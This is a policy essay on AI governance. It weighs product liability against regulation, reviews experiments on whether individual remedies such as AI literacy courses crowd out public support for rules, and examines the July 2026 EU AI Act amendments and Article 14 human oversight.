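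AI companies could do much the same by asking users to approve each action an agent takes. An approval screen can prevent harm if people read it, but it can also serve mainly as evidence that the user agreed. Courts can discourage the latter use by asking whether an ordinary user could realistically have caught the error. The trials with trained physicians suggest that users often could not have.

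### The argument of September 2026

The American dispute began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a slower pace of AI development to allow more time for safety. The heads of rival companies said they agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that they were free to slow down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that he opposed giving them an exemption from antitrust law. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

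In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale are wrong to treat this as an argument against regulation. Aviation has both liability and regulation, and Marcus thinks it needs both to be safe. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, adds that cars, drugs and finance also combine government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability.

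Marcus had made the case in more detail before the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Hawley had two serious reasons: agencies often end up serving the industries they supervise, and a $100 billion lawsuit would frighten any company. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, that it was unclear how existing law applied to AI, and that no law dealt well with misinformation produced in billions of pieces. The last point falls under Shavell's third test, because a harm spread over millions of people may give none of them enough reason to sue. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

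The analogy with aviation shows that liability and regulation can coexist, but not that each adds enough to justify its cost. Marcus also goes too far in saying that liability is pointless without the right regulation, since Air Canada lost under ordinary law, as did the banks in American disputes over cash machines. Sacks's quoted objection to an approval process that would replace lawsuits has some merit, but it doesn't apply to rules that leave lawsuits available, as those in the models of Kolstad and colleagues and of D'Antoni and Tabbach do.

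Legal scholars make a stronger case for putting liability first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. For Weil, the core problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and liability addresses this directly. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, but a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, and to delay a release if it can't find any.

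That last incentive depends on the kind of liability. An article from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, calls liability the most suitable tool for many AI risks but notes that negligence is narrow. Courts applying it ask whether the developer skipped a reasonable precaution, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability covers both decisions. The article responds to Kevin Frazier, who favours a federal moratorium on state rules because he thinks judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply them consistently, and that conflicting rules would hurt small developers most. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence and observes that ordinary injury law will largely govern frontier AI as long as advance regulation stays weak.

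To address harms too large to pay for, Weil also proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a type of failure usually does $10 million of harm, but one time in 1,000 it does $1 trillion. The expected harm from each failure is then about $1 billion, and a court would have to charge the developer that much for an ordinary $10 million accident. This would give the developer the right incentive before any catastrophe. But the award would be a hundred times the damage done, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times. The proposal also fails if no smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe.

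The European Union is a poor example of liability replacing regulation, because developers there will face both. Constantin describes the EU as having already made the choice Sacks recommends, because from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, but the AI Act remains. The EU also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian politician Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the firms that build, adapt and deploy a system. Recent incidents with AI agents have also raised the question of who should pay when a system does harm during testing, before anyone has sold it.

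### How far do markets reward safety?

Sacks also relied on market pressure, and a mathematical model from October 2026 suggests that this pressure works better on some firms than on others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money through penalties or damage to its reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

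The model assumes diminishing returns to safety data. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data and *b*/*n*^β is the part of the cost that more data can reduce. If β is one half, halving that part takes four times as much data. The model gives more weight to the agencies' own data than to the supplier's because the agencies' data fit the task better.

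Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. For example, if an improvement costs an agency $10 and earns it $12, the agency will pay for it, even if $5 of the $12 comes from customers who leave a rival and the industry as a whole loses $3. This investment isn't necessarily too much for the public, since customers gain as well. The supplier may invest too little. If its safety work costs $10 and is worth $16 to the agencies, but it can recover only $8 in fees, it won't do the work.

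In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety rule for either the supplier or the agencies raises safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier away. In the earlier model, by contrast, weak rules for the specialist alone made products less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler costs and lack of competition among the downstream firms, so the warning about weak rules may not hold in competitive markets. Neither result settles the argument between Sacks and Marcus. Tsoy's model covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, not the catastrophes that worried Amodei.

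### What American states require of frontier developers

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

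The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 18 hours or less. But disclosure may have more effect through the courts than through fines. A published framework shows a judge what the developer itself considered reasonable, which makes the standard of care less uncertain. Victims can learn from an incident report that they have someone to sue. These disclosures help little if no lawsuit is possible, and a lawsuit is harder to win without them, so disclosure and liability are complements here.

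This could also backfire, because a developer that expects a court to hold it to its own framework may promise less in it. A legal minimum for the framework's contents would limit this, as would auditors who examine the developer's conduct as well as its documents.

New York's law covers only developers with revenue above a threshold, which is nearly the reverse of what Schmitz's model implies. In that model, rich firms need regulation least, because they can pay for the harm they cause. A threshold still makes sense if only the largest developers can build the most dangerous systems, since the harm might exceed even their assets. But a small company can download a powerful AI model, remove its safety training and sell the result. New York's law wouldn't cover this because the company's revenue would be too low, and the company wouldn't have enough money to compensate its victims.

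## Does investing in human judgement weaken public support for regulation?

Laws such as New York's need political support, which might fall if voters are offered a cheaper remedy. A course in checking AI output costs voters little and places no requirements on the companies that build AI. If such courses crowded out regulation, people could lose more protection than they gained. Jutla made a similar argument against AI literacy, by analogy with gambling. The most direct experiments on this effect concern climate policy, and their results conflict.

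### Changing the players or the rules

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that remedies aimed at individuals draw attention and support away from changes to the system. They compare society to a game. An i-frame policy (*i* for individual) helps the players play better, for example with calorie labels or classes on managing money. An s-frame policy (*s* for system) changes the rules, for example with a tax, a ban or a safety standard. An AI literacy course fits the i-frame and most legal safeguards fit the s-frame, though Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, a legal duty to train staff, has elements of both.

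Chater and Loewenstein had spent much of their careers on i-frame policies, especially nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option, as when an employer enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out. They changed their minds partly because nudges achieve so little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American government nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points, and selective publication accounted for about 70% of the difference.

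Chater and Loewenstein think a weak remedy can do harm because people who adopt it often won't add a stronger one. People find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once, and they tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more they blame individuals, the less they blame the system. Taking one step can also relieve the worry that would have led to the next. The psychologist Elke Weber found that American farmers who had adapted their own methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy.

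Work on individual remedies also takes up the limited time of ministers and researchers. The imbalance grows because officials respect evidence from randomised trials most, and i-frame policies are easier to test that way. A government can send different letters to different taxpayers, but it can seldom give them different tax systems. Among AI safeguards, researchers have likewise run randomised trials of literacy lessons and phishing training, while the case for liability rests mostly on mathematical models and comparisons between countries.

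### Why a company might pay for advice to the public

Companies that oppose regulation have often paid to promote individual responsibility. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from a book by Chater and Loewenstein, describes a 1971 American television advertisement in which an actor dressed as a Native American weeps over litter. Its message was "People start pollution. People can stop it." The sponsors included makers of cans and glass bottles, who were fighting laws that would have required refundable deposits on packaging.

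In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the personal carbon footprint. Nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004, and campaigners and government agencies then built their own calculators. Chater and Loewenstein see the same sequence in several industries. Companies describe a problem as one of personal responsibility, and behavioural scientists, who study personal failings, offer to help. Politicians hope that this help will make taxes and rules unnecessary. Meanwhile the companies keep lobbying over the rules, which they know have more effect. Chater and Loewenstein don't accuse the scientists of bad faith, and they attribute the companies' conduct more to commercial incentives than to greedy executives.

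Chater and Loewenstein's closest parallel to AI literacy is financial literacy. American law mostly lets firms sell complicated loans and investments as long as they disclose the terms. As the products became harder to understand, policymakers turned to teaching people about them. They quote the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argued in 2008 that this approach blames consumers for their own troubles, "shaming them and deflecting calls for effective market regulation". An AI company that publishes a warning about errors and then supports courses in spotting them would follow a similar model.

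*It's on You* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2026) extends the argument to gun violence, opioids, inequality and other problems. The history shows that companies promoted individual remedies while fighting regulation, presumably because they expected to benefit. It is much weaker evidence that the promotion reduced public support for regulation. BP may have improved its image by promoting the carbon footprint without changing anyone's view of a carbon tax. The United States might have had no such tax even without that campaign, and a simpler explanation for its absence is that voters dislike higher energy prices.

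The best-known reply came from Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler. In *Conspiracy Theory* (2023), he argues that governments mostly use behavioural science to reform systems, not to alter individual behaviour, and that there is no empirical support for the idea that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely.

For the first claim, Sunstein gave the example of fuel-economy rules in an interview, CHIBE's *I-frame, S-frame, and the Use of Behavioral Economics in Government*. Strict rules for carmakers are hard to justify unless buyers gain from them, and buyers who wanted an efficient car could already choose one. Behavioural economists provided the justification by showing that people give too little weight to future savings on fuel. Similarly, automatic enrolment in pensions began as a nudge, and in December 2022 Congress made it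 compulsory for many employers. Research on human judgement could support AI rules in the same way. For example, a study of individual doctors that finds they still follow flawed AI advice after training is also an argument for requiring better safeguards in the software.

Sunstein's second claim is too strong. When he made it, experiments had already found that offering a nudge can reduce support for a tax. His claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody has shown that a government abandoned a reform for this reason.

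### A carbon tax with a cheaper option beside it

Loewenstein published those experiments in 2019 with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. In the first, 201 people recruited online read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a default that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants rated how effective and how painful each policy would be, then imagined being a policymaker. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, while the others could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither.

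When only the tax was available, 70.3% adopted it. When the default was available too, 55.0% adopted the tax, either alone or together with the default. The second group could choose both at no cost.

The table gives the main comparisons from all six experiments. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the nudge had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

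| Comparison | People | Support for carbon tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70.3% | 55.0% | 0.025 |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 71.9% | 63.4% | 0.069 |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's cost | 399 | 45.5% | 37.7% | 0.114 |
| Green default, cost stressed | 402 | 45.0% | 26.0% | below 0.001 |
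| Pension nudge, cost stressed | 400 | 43.7% | 44.3% | 0.910 |
| Order of questions varied | 409 | 60.9% | 42.5% | below 0.001 |
| Same, with policy-school alumni | 321 | 76.3% | 59.0% | 0.001 |
| Same, in the last experiment | 379 | 69.5% | 60.4% | 0.064 |

All seven comparisons that involve a green default show an effect in the same direction, though three, including both repeats of the first experiment, are not statistically significant. When Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein pooled their environmental results, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since two comparisons that used the green default and the same costly-sounding tax gave drops of 8 and 19 points.

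Adding a remedy for the same problem reduced support for the tax, but adding the pension nudge did not. This rules out the explanation that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once.

In later experiments, some people decided on the default before they considered the tax. This reduced support for the tax by about as much as offering both together. The order also mattered outside climate policy. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was 59.2% when people considered it first and 41.0% when they had already decided on a pension nudge. Considering the more expensive policy first did not reduce support for the cheaper one. About 86% supported the green default and 75% the pension nudge, whichever policy came first.

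Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found a similar effect among people who know about policy. They surveyed 641 alumni of a public-policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Deciding on the green default first cut their support for the carbon tax by 17 points. Their support for expanding Social Security fell by 10 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Although these graduates could have learned about carbon taxes in class, they rated the tax as slightly less effective than the default.

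In the last experiment, telling people honestly how little the default would do removed the crowding-out. Some people read, before deciding on anything, that the default would have only a small effect and that most emissions come from other sources. Of these, 71.5% supported the tax, compared with 60.4% of those who had considered the default first without this information. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well, with 73.0% supporting the tax. Neither message significantly changed support for the default, which stayed at around 80%.

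Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein conclude that nudges give people false hope that a problem can be solved without paying for it. The results only partly fit this explanation. Even people who correctly rated the tax as more effective than the default supported the tax less when the default was available. If crowding-out came from a wish to avoid a painful tax, stressing the pain should have increased it, but it did not in the experiment that tested this.

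All of these decisions were hypothetical, and most participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. A fall in support also matters more when it eliminates a majority. In the first experiment, a majority still chose the tax, but in the experiment that varied the order with the general public, support dropped from a clear majority to a minority.

Evidence beyond these surveys suggests a smaller effect. In a 2017 study by Seth Werfel, Japanese households randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions supported a carbon tax less than other households. But Chater and Loewenstein also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for environmental policies only slightly.

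### Hearing about individual remedies

A government's literacy campaign mostly reaches people as news or advice, and few of them will ever choose between it and a law. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, tested whether merely learning about individual remedies changes people's views. Their two experiments had 1,800 participants and covered climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about systemic ones, such as taxes and mandates.

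People who had learned about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to propose such policies, and to hold individuals rather than organisations responsible for solving the problem. In the second experiment they were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. Hagmann and colleagues call this an "attentional opportunity cost", since attention given to one approach is not available for the other.

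The donation result is the closest match to AI literacy in this research, because it involves education and a real act. But people had to choose between two charities, so someone who learned about awareness campaigns and came to care more about both approaches could still give to only one. Voters don't face that trade-off, because they can support both a course and a law.

In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in two other countries and did not find it. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies. One group saw eight individual remedies, another saw eight systemic ones, and a third saw five of each. Afterwards, all three groups were about equally supportive of measures such as carbon taxes and investment in public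 transport, and they gave similar answers about how much the system needed to change and how far the government was responsible.

The second experiment was a stronger test. About 625 adults from the general Australian population either rated eight individual policies, rated eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. All the policies concerned energy, because the 2019 experiments had found crowding-out only when both remedies addressed the same problem. Again, the groups did not differ significantly on any main measure.

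Differences in design explain some of the conflict with the 2019 experiments. In the first of those experiments, everyone read about the green default, but some people could adopt only the tax. Ghasemi and colleagues varied what people read and gave them nothing to adopt. Reading about eight ways to save energy may not make people feel that someone has dealt with climate change, but approving a policy may, so both results could be correct.

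How each team measured support may also matter. When people make a yes-or-no decision on one carbon tax, slight doubts can change the answers of those who are nearly undecided. But doubts about the tax alone will hardly change their average rating of several policies, some of them popular and painless.

The conflict with *Costly Distractions* is harder to explain, because both teams varied what people learned. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier work had to invent policies before they answered some of the other questions. People who have just read about awareness campaigns will probably invent something similar, and doing so may make them see the whole problem in those terms. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Iranians and Australians may be less likely than Americans to think one approach must come at the expense of the other.

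Chance is another possible explanation. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two groups in the second Australian experiment had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the 2019 experiments, but only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect half that size. The Iranian and student samples were smaller, and each had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the larger effect. The Australian result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of exposure but weak evidence against a small one.

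Ghasemi and colleagues also asked people how often they came across individual remedies in daily life. Australians from the general population who saw more of them were slightly less supportive of climate policy, but also less inclined to think that individual action could replace systemic change. Students who saw more of them believed more strongly that the system needed to change. These are correlations with no consistent direction, so they are weak evidence for either side.

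Whether investing in human judgement weakens support for regulation may depend on how people interpret their own actions. Ghasemi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Sparkman and others in which recalling past environmental actions reduced support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared, and even reversed, when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values. An AI course that presents checking as a private chore might therefore have a different political effect from one that presents it as part of holding companies to account. Lund and Teel want courses to teach something close to the second view.

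### Do people who know more about AI want more rules?

Surveys about AI mostly find that people who know more about it tend to support regulation more. The largest is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

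Lundgren and Tallberg measured knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. The 23% or so of respondents who got all three right scored 0.257 points higher on support for regulation than the rest (standard error 0.047), after adjusting for country, age, education, income, political views, perceived risk and other characteristics. In a second model, which predicted whether someone agreed at all, they had about 1.67 times the odds of agreeing (coefficient 0.515). For example, if someone who missed at least one question had a 75% chance of agreeing, an otherwise similar person who got all three right would have an 83% chance.

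Knowledge about AI is linked to support for regulation, but only modestly. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.634 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk, more than twice the difference for knowledge. But adjusting for perceived risk could understate the effect of knowledge. If learning about AI makes people more worried, and worry makes them want rules, comparing equally worried people excludes that part of the effect.

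People who knew more about AI also had a stronger preference for governments, rather than technology firms, to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed at random in their aim, in who would write them, and in whether they were national or international. Respondents preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation by about 12 percentage points, and this preference was similar however much they knew about AI.

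These findings don't establish that teaching people about AI would increase their support for regulation. Randomly varying the proposals shows the effects of their features, but nobody assigned knowledge at random. People who already worry about AI companies may read more about them, and an interest in public affairs could lead to both knowledge and support for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the analysis of general support in advance and describe it as exploratory. Their quiz also measures knowledge, which differs from judgement because a person can know that Anthropic is an AI company and still accept a wrong answer from its chatbot.

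A smaller survey suggests that confidence matters as well as knowledge. In *When citizens support AI policies*, Liu, Makady and colleagues (2024) analysed a national sample of 1,252 people. Those who followed news about AI talked about it more, those who talked about it had higher AI literacy, and those with higher literacy were more supportive of AI policies and regulation. The whole chain held only among people with high "AI efficacy", roughly a belief in their own ability to deal with AI. Crowding-out would predict the opposite, since people who feel able to cope might see less need for rules. But all the answers came from one survey, so the order of the chain is an assumption, and wanting regulation could equally lead someone to follow the news.

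*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to map which answers depended on which others. Whether people had heard of the EU's planned AI rules depended mainly on whether they looked for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's plans were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. A course might therefore make people better informed about regulation without changing how much of it they want. These results, too, are correlations, and the researchers decided in advance which kinds of answer could influence others.

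The clearest hint about causation comes from a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, which *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes briefly. Presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The experiment varied the message, not participants' knowledge, but it suggests that knowledgeable people respond to news of a danger by wanting rules instead of relying on their own skill.

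### Trust in the companies

A course can also change how much people trust AI and its makers, and greater trust could reduce support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI development. The figure shrank to 0.14 once the model included perceived risk, so part of the link may exist because people who trust the companies see less danger. Trust in the technology itself predicted opposition to a slowdown slightly more strongly than trust in the companies did, while people who trusted government more were more supportive of one. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support, at 0.49.

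If these correlations were causal, a course's effect on support for slowing AI would depend on its content. A course that raised trust in AI technology by half a standard deviation, and changed nothing else, would lower support by about 0.09 standard deviations, while one that raised perceived risk by the same amount would increase it by about 0.25. A company that taught people how useful its chatbot can be, with a short warning about errors, might unintentionally lower support, whereas an independent course built around the tool's failures might raise it.

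Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The two surveys used different questions, which may explain the difference. Someone who trusts AI companies might well agree that AI "requires regulation" and still object to slowing it down. Agreeing with the general statement requires no sacrifice, but slower development could mean waiting longer for products they like. For the same reason, high support for regulation in general is a poor guide to how people would vote on a rule with obvious drawbacks.

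An experiment presented in April 2026, *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, addresses causation more directly. It uses a sample of 2,000 American adults to test whether AI literacy leads people to take part in AI policy, and whether it does so through confidence, trust in AI, a sense that the subject matters to them, or civic responsibility. The published summary describes the design but doesn't report any findings.

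### From green defaults to AI courses

The AI surveys and the climate experiments concern different groups of people. In the surveys, the people who knew more about AI wanted more rules. In the climate experiments, people lost interest in a tax because a remedy was available for the public at large. A literacy programme could have both effects. If 5% of voters take a course and support for an AI law rises by 8 points among them, overall support rises by 0.4 points. But if support also falls by 1 point among the other 95%, who only hear about the programme, the net effect is a drop of about half a point in overall support.

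Several differences suggest that crowding-out would be weaker for AI courses than for green defaults. A default works while people do nothing, so they can easily believe it has solved the problem. A course takes effort, and a good one shows people how often they still get things wrong. In the 2019 experiments, telling people how little the default would achieve removed crowding-out. A course that explains its limits would contain a similar message, but a campaign that tells people they can protect themselves would not.

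Carbon taxes also differ from AI rules because households pay them directly, while the cost of AI rules falls first on companies. Crowding-out disappeared when people learned that the carbon tax need not leave them worse off, so a cheap alternative may do less to weaken support for a rule that seems free to voters. A rule that removed a popular chatbot feature, or made people prove their age to use a chatbot, would be more like the tax because it would affect people directly.

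The pension nudge suggests that crowding-out may also require both remedies to address the same problem. If so, a course in spotting fake images might weaken support for a law on fake images but not for a law on the security of frontier models. Even on fake images, people may not see the course and the law as substitutes. A green default and a carbon tax can each cut emissions without the other, whereas lessons in checking for watermarks only work if images have watermarks, so the lessons might increase demand for a law requiring them.

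These reasons to expect a smaller effect are not evidence of one. A direct test could randomly assign people to take a real course, only read that the government was funding it, or hear nothing about it. All three groups would then vote on a specific AI rule with a stated cost, immediately and again some months later. Half of each group could also read how many errors people still miss after training, to test whether being honest about the limits of courses works as it did for defaults.

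Even proven crowding-out wouldn't always make a course a mistake. If a course prevents *c* harmful events a year, a law would prevent a further *l*, and the course lowers the chance of passing the law by *d*, the course does more harm than good only if

*d* × *l* > *c*.

If a course prevents 10 frauds a year and a law would prevent 500, the course is worth having unless it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 2 percentage points. Experiments on voters can't measure this reduction, *d*, because a fall in public support may have a large effect on a law that was close to passing or failing, and no effect on one that was certain to pass or had no chance.

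## Do lawmakers trade human judgement against other rules, or build them together?

We can also look for a trade-off in enacted laws, because legislators often decide on training and other rules together. In July 2026 a single European Union regulation weakened the duty to train staff, postponed the rules for high-risk AI and added new bans on AI systems. This is not what we would expect if lawmakers treated training and other rules as substitutes, because they would then strengthen one as they weakened the other.

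### Three versions of Article 4

From February 2025, the AI Act of 2024 required firms that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. This did not guarantee that staff would be AI literate, because firms had to comply only "to their best extent" and the Act did not define a sufficient level.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing firms' AI literacy duty. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission and national governments would only have encouraged firms to train people, for example by offering courses. The Commission argued that one duty for every kind of firm was ineffective and added to costs, particularly for small firms. It also said that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", but did not test whether firms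 would train as many people without an obligation. It carried out no impact assessment for the package, saying that there were no policy options to compare, although it could have compared keeping, softening and dropping the duty. Its estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million were for all the changes together.

National governments, acting through the Council, supported a voluntary approach to AI literacy, while the European Parliament wanted a binding duty. Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The vote covered many other changes, so it doesn't measure support for the literacy duty alone.

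The compromise, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Firms must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding obligation of means, which requires effort but not a particular result.

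Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a 20-hour course and they still follow flawed AI advice, as the physicians in the Pakistani trial did. A regulator could have asked under the old text whether the doctors' AI literacy was sufficient, but the course is probably enough to comply with the new one. Finishing a course doesn't mean doctors will catch errors, though the old text was so vague that it may not have achieved much more than the new one.

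The same regulation may also have made ignoring the duty riskier for some large developers. The Commission's AI Office will directly supervise certain systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model. It can fine those developers for breaking any applicable provision, even if the original Act listed no EU-wide fine for it, as appears to be the case with Article 4.

### What else changed in the same law

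| Rule | Change in July 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy | Firms must support it, not ensure a sufficient level | Looser |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Later |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | Start moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | Later |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Four more months, to 2 December 2026, for generators already on the market | Slightly later |
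| Systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stricter |

Lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A system first sold before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to private employers for years without meeting the rules.

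The postponed rules include a training duty. In its proposal, the Commission offered reassurance that firms using high-risk systems would still have to train the people who oversee them. But that duty is in Article 26, which now starts in December 2027 at the earliest, so only the weaker Article 4 applies until then. Lawmakers who saw the two duties as substitutes would have had a reason to keep Article 4 strong until Article 26 took effect.

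The bans were not in the Commission's proposal. The Council and Parliament each added one in the spring of 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers' examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The legal and technical safeguards are complements here, because the ban gives a company a reason to install a filter, and the filter can keep its product legal. Training the public to check AI output would do little for the victims, because it would not let them stop someone else from making an image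 of them.

### Would a trade-off have looked different?

The training duty and the high-risk rules both became weaker, at least for a time, whereas a trade-off would most simply predict that they would move in opposite directions. A shared cause could explain this, since the whole package was meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU law. Lawmakers also gave separate official reasons for the two changes. They did not say that better-trained staff made it safe to delay the high-risk rules, or that the delay made training more important.

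But a shared cause can hide a trade-off. Suppose missing standards alone would have led lawmakers to delay the high-risk rules by 18 months, but their worry about weaker training cut the delay to 16. The two safeguards would still appear to have weakened together. Legislators also vote on whole packages, and their published reasons may not be the ones that persuaded them.

We can therefore learn little from one law about how lawmakers usually behave. Comparing the successive public drafts of many laws would give better evidence. If negotiators repeatedly dropped a rule soon after somebody offered more training, and kept similar rules when nobody had offered it, this would suggest that training displaced regulation.

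### A legal rule that depends on people

Article 14 of the AI Act makes legal protection depend on people's ability to oversee AI. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The supplier must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias.

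Lawmakers intended oversight partly as a backup, particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. But the parts of oversight also depend on each other. A stop button is useless unless someone notices a problem and has permission to press it. Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for the button, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

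Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Tiredness, workload and responsibility for the outcome all affect how carefully people check, and the employer has far more control over these than the supplier. Yet only the supplier has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias, and it might try to meet that duty with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should be read to give employers a similar duty, and that regulators should judge both employers and suppliers by whether the oversight works. The poor results of general warnings about AI, described earlier, support that standard.

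Proving that oversight failed will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose supplier promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool falls short of the promised 80%. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the tool too much, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one person proves nothing. A court can't tell from one decision which of these happened. Records of how long overseers spent on many decisions would help, because someone who approves each list in five seconds is probably not checking it.

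Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check may add less than it seems, because both people see the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

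### When human oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Article 14 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the evidence on rules of this kind comes from elsewhere. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

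An agency can easily get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official approve each one without much thought. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

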